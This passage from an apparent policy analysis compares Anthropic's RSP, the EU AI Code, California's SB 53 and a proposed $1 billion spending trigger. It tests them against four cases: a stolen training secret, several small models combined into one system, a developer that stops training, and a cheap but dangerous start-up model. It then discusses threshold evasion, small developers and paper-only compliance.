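| Situation | RSP | EU Code | SB 53 | $1 billion trigger |
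|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief takes an algorithmic secret but no weights | No specific duty | General security duties apply; duty to report is doubtful | Only what the company promised | Covers the company; the law could protect secrets |
| Several smaller models form a powerful system | Applies | Applies if a component exceeds the EU threshold | Mostly limited to whistleblower protection | Covers the company |
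| The company stops training frontier models | Applies until the company changes it | Applies while the company has covered models | Applies while revenue stays high | Lapses after a full calendar year |
| A small firm trains a dangerous model cheaply | Doesn't apply | Relevant only if the Commission designates the model | Doesn't apply below the compute threshold | Doesn't apply |

#### A stolen secret

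SB 53 offers little protection if an employee gives a foreign government an unpublished training method, because its rules on security and theft cover only model weights. The foreign government might use the method to build a dangerous model, but that falls outside the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which is based on what a developer does with its own models. The company would break the law only if it had promised in its published framework to protect such secrets and failed to do so.

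The Code does more, because a company that had neglected its general security measures would be in breach whatever the thief took. It is less clear whether the company would have to report the theft. The Code's definition of weight theft, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, includes "associated assets of a model", which might cover a training method. But the reporting duty covers incidents that a model's involvement led to, and the employee didn't need a model to pass on the method.

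The RSP doesn't mention algorithmic secrets. Its security recommendations focus on misuse of Anthropic's products and on stolen or altered models. But Anthropic plans to search its development logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders, which might catch an employee who stole such secrets. If the theft showed that a safeguard had failed, the company would probably have to discuss it in its next Risk Report. These texts offer little protection against such a theft, and that protection comes mainly from their company-wide duties.

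#### Several models in one system

A system of ten models, each trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, would use five times California's threshold in total, but no single model would exceed it. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Pistillo and Villalobos for four other ways to reach frontier performance below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using a lot of compute for inference.

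SB 53 counts compute separately for each model, so a company that had trained only these ten models would have no duties under the act. If it had also trained a frontier model, the act would cover the company, but the required framework would apply only to its frontier models. The act encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

The California act's whistleblower rules are broader than the rest of the act because they use the term "foundation model", which includes general-purpose models of any size, instead of "frontier model". A safety employee at a frontier developer is therefore protected when reporting a catastrophic danger from the ten smaller models. Ball and Ramakrishnan hoped a mixed design could work this way, with one large model bringing the company under the law and the duty then applying to its other models too.

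All ten models exceed the EU's lower threshold, so the Code applies. If each had used 9 × 10^24 operations, the EU's presumption of systemic risk would not apply to any of them. The Code governs models, not the systems built from them, but a Signatory's risk assessment should consider the surrounding software, the computing power available for each answer, and interactions with other models. Once the Code covers a model, a large increase in inference compute can require the company to update its report on that model. *Beyond Training* concludes that no existing regime attaches a duty to inference, but this is right only about what brings a model under a regime.

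Anthropic's thresholds best cover systems made of small models, because they concern what "AI systems" can do and don't mention compute. But because the trigger is capability, Anthropic decides whether a system has crossed a threshold.

#### A company that stops training

Suppose a company with $5 billion in yearly revenue stops training models and only sells access to a frontier model it already has. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and has no rule for when a company stops being one. As long as its revenue stays above the threshold, the company must still follow its framework, review it every year and keep its reporting channel open.

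Under a spending trigger, the company's duties would end too early. If the company stopped its research at the end of 2027, Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause would cover it through 2028, because of its 2027 spending, but not in 2029, when it could still be selling a dangerous model and storing the weights. Lawmakers could also cover anyone who holds a frontier model, but they would then again need a definition of a frontier model.

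The Code's duties would end more gradually. The security duty would usually last as long as the company kept the weights, and the company would have to keep its documentation for at least ten years after putting the model on the market.

If the company had adopted the RSP's wording, it would still have to keep an RSO and publish Risk Reports. But it could cancel these commitments, and it would have less reason to keep funding the work once it had left the frontier. A statute would make the most difference in this case, because the company couldn't repeal it.

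#### A cheap and dangerous model

Finally, suppose a start-up with 20 employees spends $3 million training a model on the outputs of a larger one, and the new model is very good at designing pathogens. The RSP binds only Anthropic. The start-up is far below the billion-dollar trigger, and SB 53 doesn't apply if the model used fewer than 10^26 operations. California's legislators wrote in the act's findings that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that the state might then need more laws.

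Only the EU can cover the start-up, because the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold. Article 55 of the AI Act would then apply. If the start-up signed the Code, it could write a less detailed report on the model because it is small.

The four cases suggest that regulating how a developer is run would be a smaller change than making its duties permanent. Company-wide duties already help when someone steals a secret or a company stops training, so the frameworks are a precedent for what a law can govern. They are a poor guide to how strict the law should be, because companies chose duties they could accept and kept the power to drop them. The frameworks also do not apply to the start-up, which made no promises.

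### Could a company split itself up?

A developer might divide its research among several companies so that none of them spent $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one. Under banking law, for instance, the test is whether the companies are under common control. There are also so few frontier developers that an attempt would be obvious. Under California's act, a developer's revenue similarly includes that of every company that controls it, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. But the act doesn't define control, so a laboratory that depended on one large investor for its money and chips might still be counted separately from that investor.

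Developers can similarly avoid model-based triggers. Toner and Fist, who reported on workshops about frontier regulation in 2023, compared the problem to the US rule requiring banks to report transactions above $10,000, which has led many people to break up large payments. They expected strict rules to give developers a similar incentive to count compute creatively.

Revenue is harder to disguise because accountants already audit it, but a revenue threshold would miss well-funded laboratories with nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, for example, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. A spending threshold could cover such a laboratory but would be harder to apply at a company like Google, which would have to decide how much of a shared data centre or an engineer's time counted as advanced AI research. A law that covered companies above either threshold would be harder to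 avoid than a law that used only one.

### What about small developers?

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to the problem of dangerous abilities spreading to many small developers. They think the largest companies would still need their own rules, because the most capable systems would pose distinctive risks. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models could threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They have more confidence in heavy investment to protect critical infrastructure from misuse of AI.

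A performance test could cover a small developer regardless of its money or compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The start-up's model might still fall outside that definition if it excelled at biology but was mediocre at everything else. A developer also can't be sure how a model will perform before training it. That is a drawback in California, because when the state recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them.

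Basing duties on tests for dangerous abilities would catch the start-up's model, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it would discourage developers from looking for those abilities. A better solution may be two levels of regulation, with a few basic duties for anyone whose model proves dangerous and fuller company-wide duties for large developers. SB 53 already has two levels, but even the lower one starts at 10^26 operations. The EU's power to designate smaller models could fill part of the gap, if officials find out about those models in time.

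### Would companies just produce paperwork?

SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers disclose, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee acknowledged, so a company could satisfy much of the law by describing weak practices accurately. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the choice of trigger doesn't determine how strict a law is, since a law that covers companies could require anything from a short disclosure to constant inspections. They say that, for now, regulation should mainly help governments and the public understand the risks, which honest disclosures would do even if they described poor practices.

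Company-wide duties are especially easy to satisfy on paper. An inspector can confirm in a few minutes that a safety officer exists, but will need much longer to find out whether the officer could stop a release. Bank regulators reduce this problem by setting minimum levels of capital and sending examiners to check the books. Nobody has yet found a number that measures a frontier developer's safety as well as capital measures a bank's ability to absorb losses.

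Regulators could instead ask for evidence that the arrangements work, such as a list of releases the officer has delayed or the results of a simulated break-in. They would also need to test the models. If outside testers could quickly get a model to help design a weapon, that would be good evidence that the company's safety programme was failing, even if its paperwork was in order.
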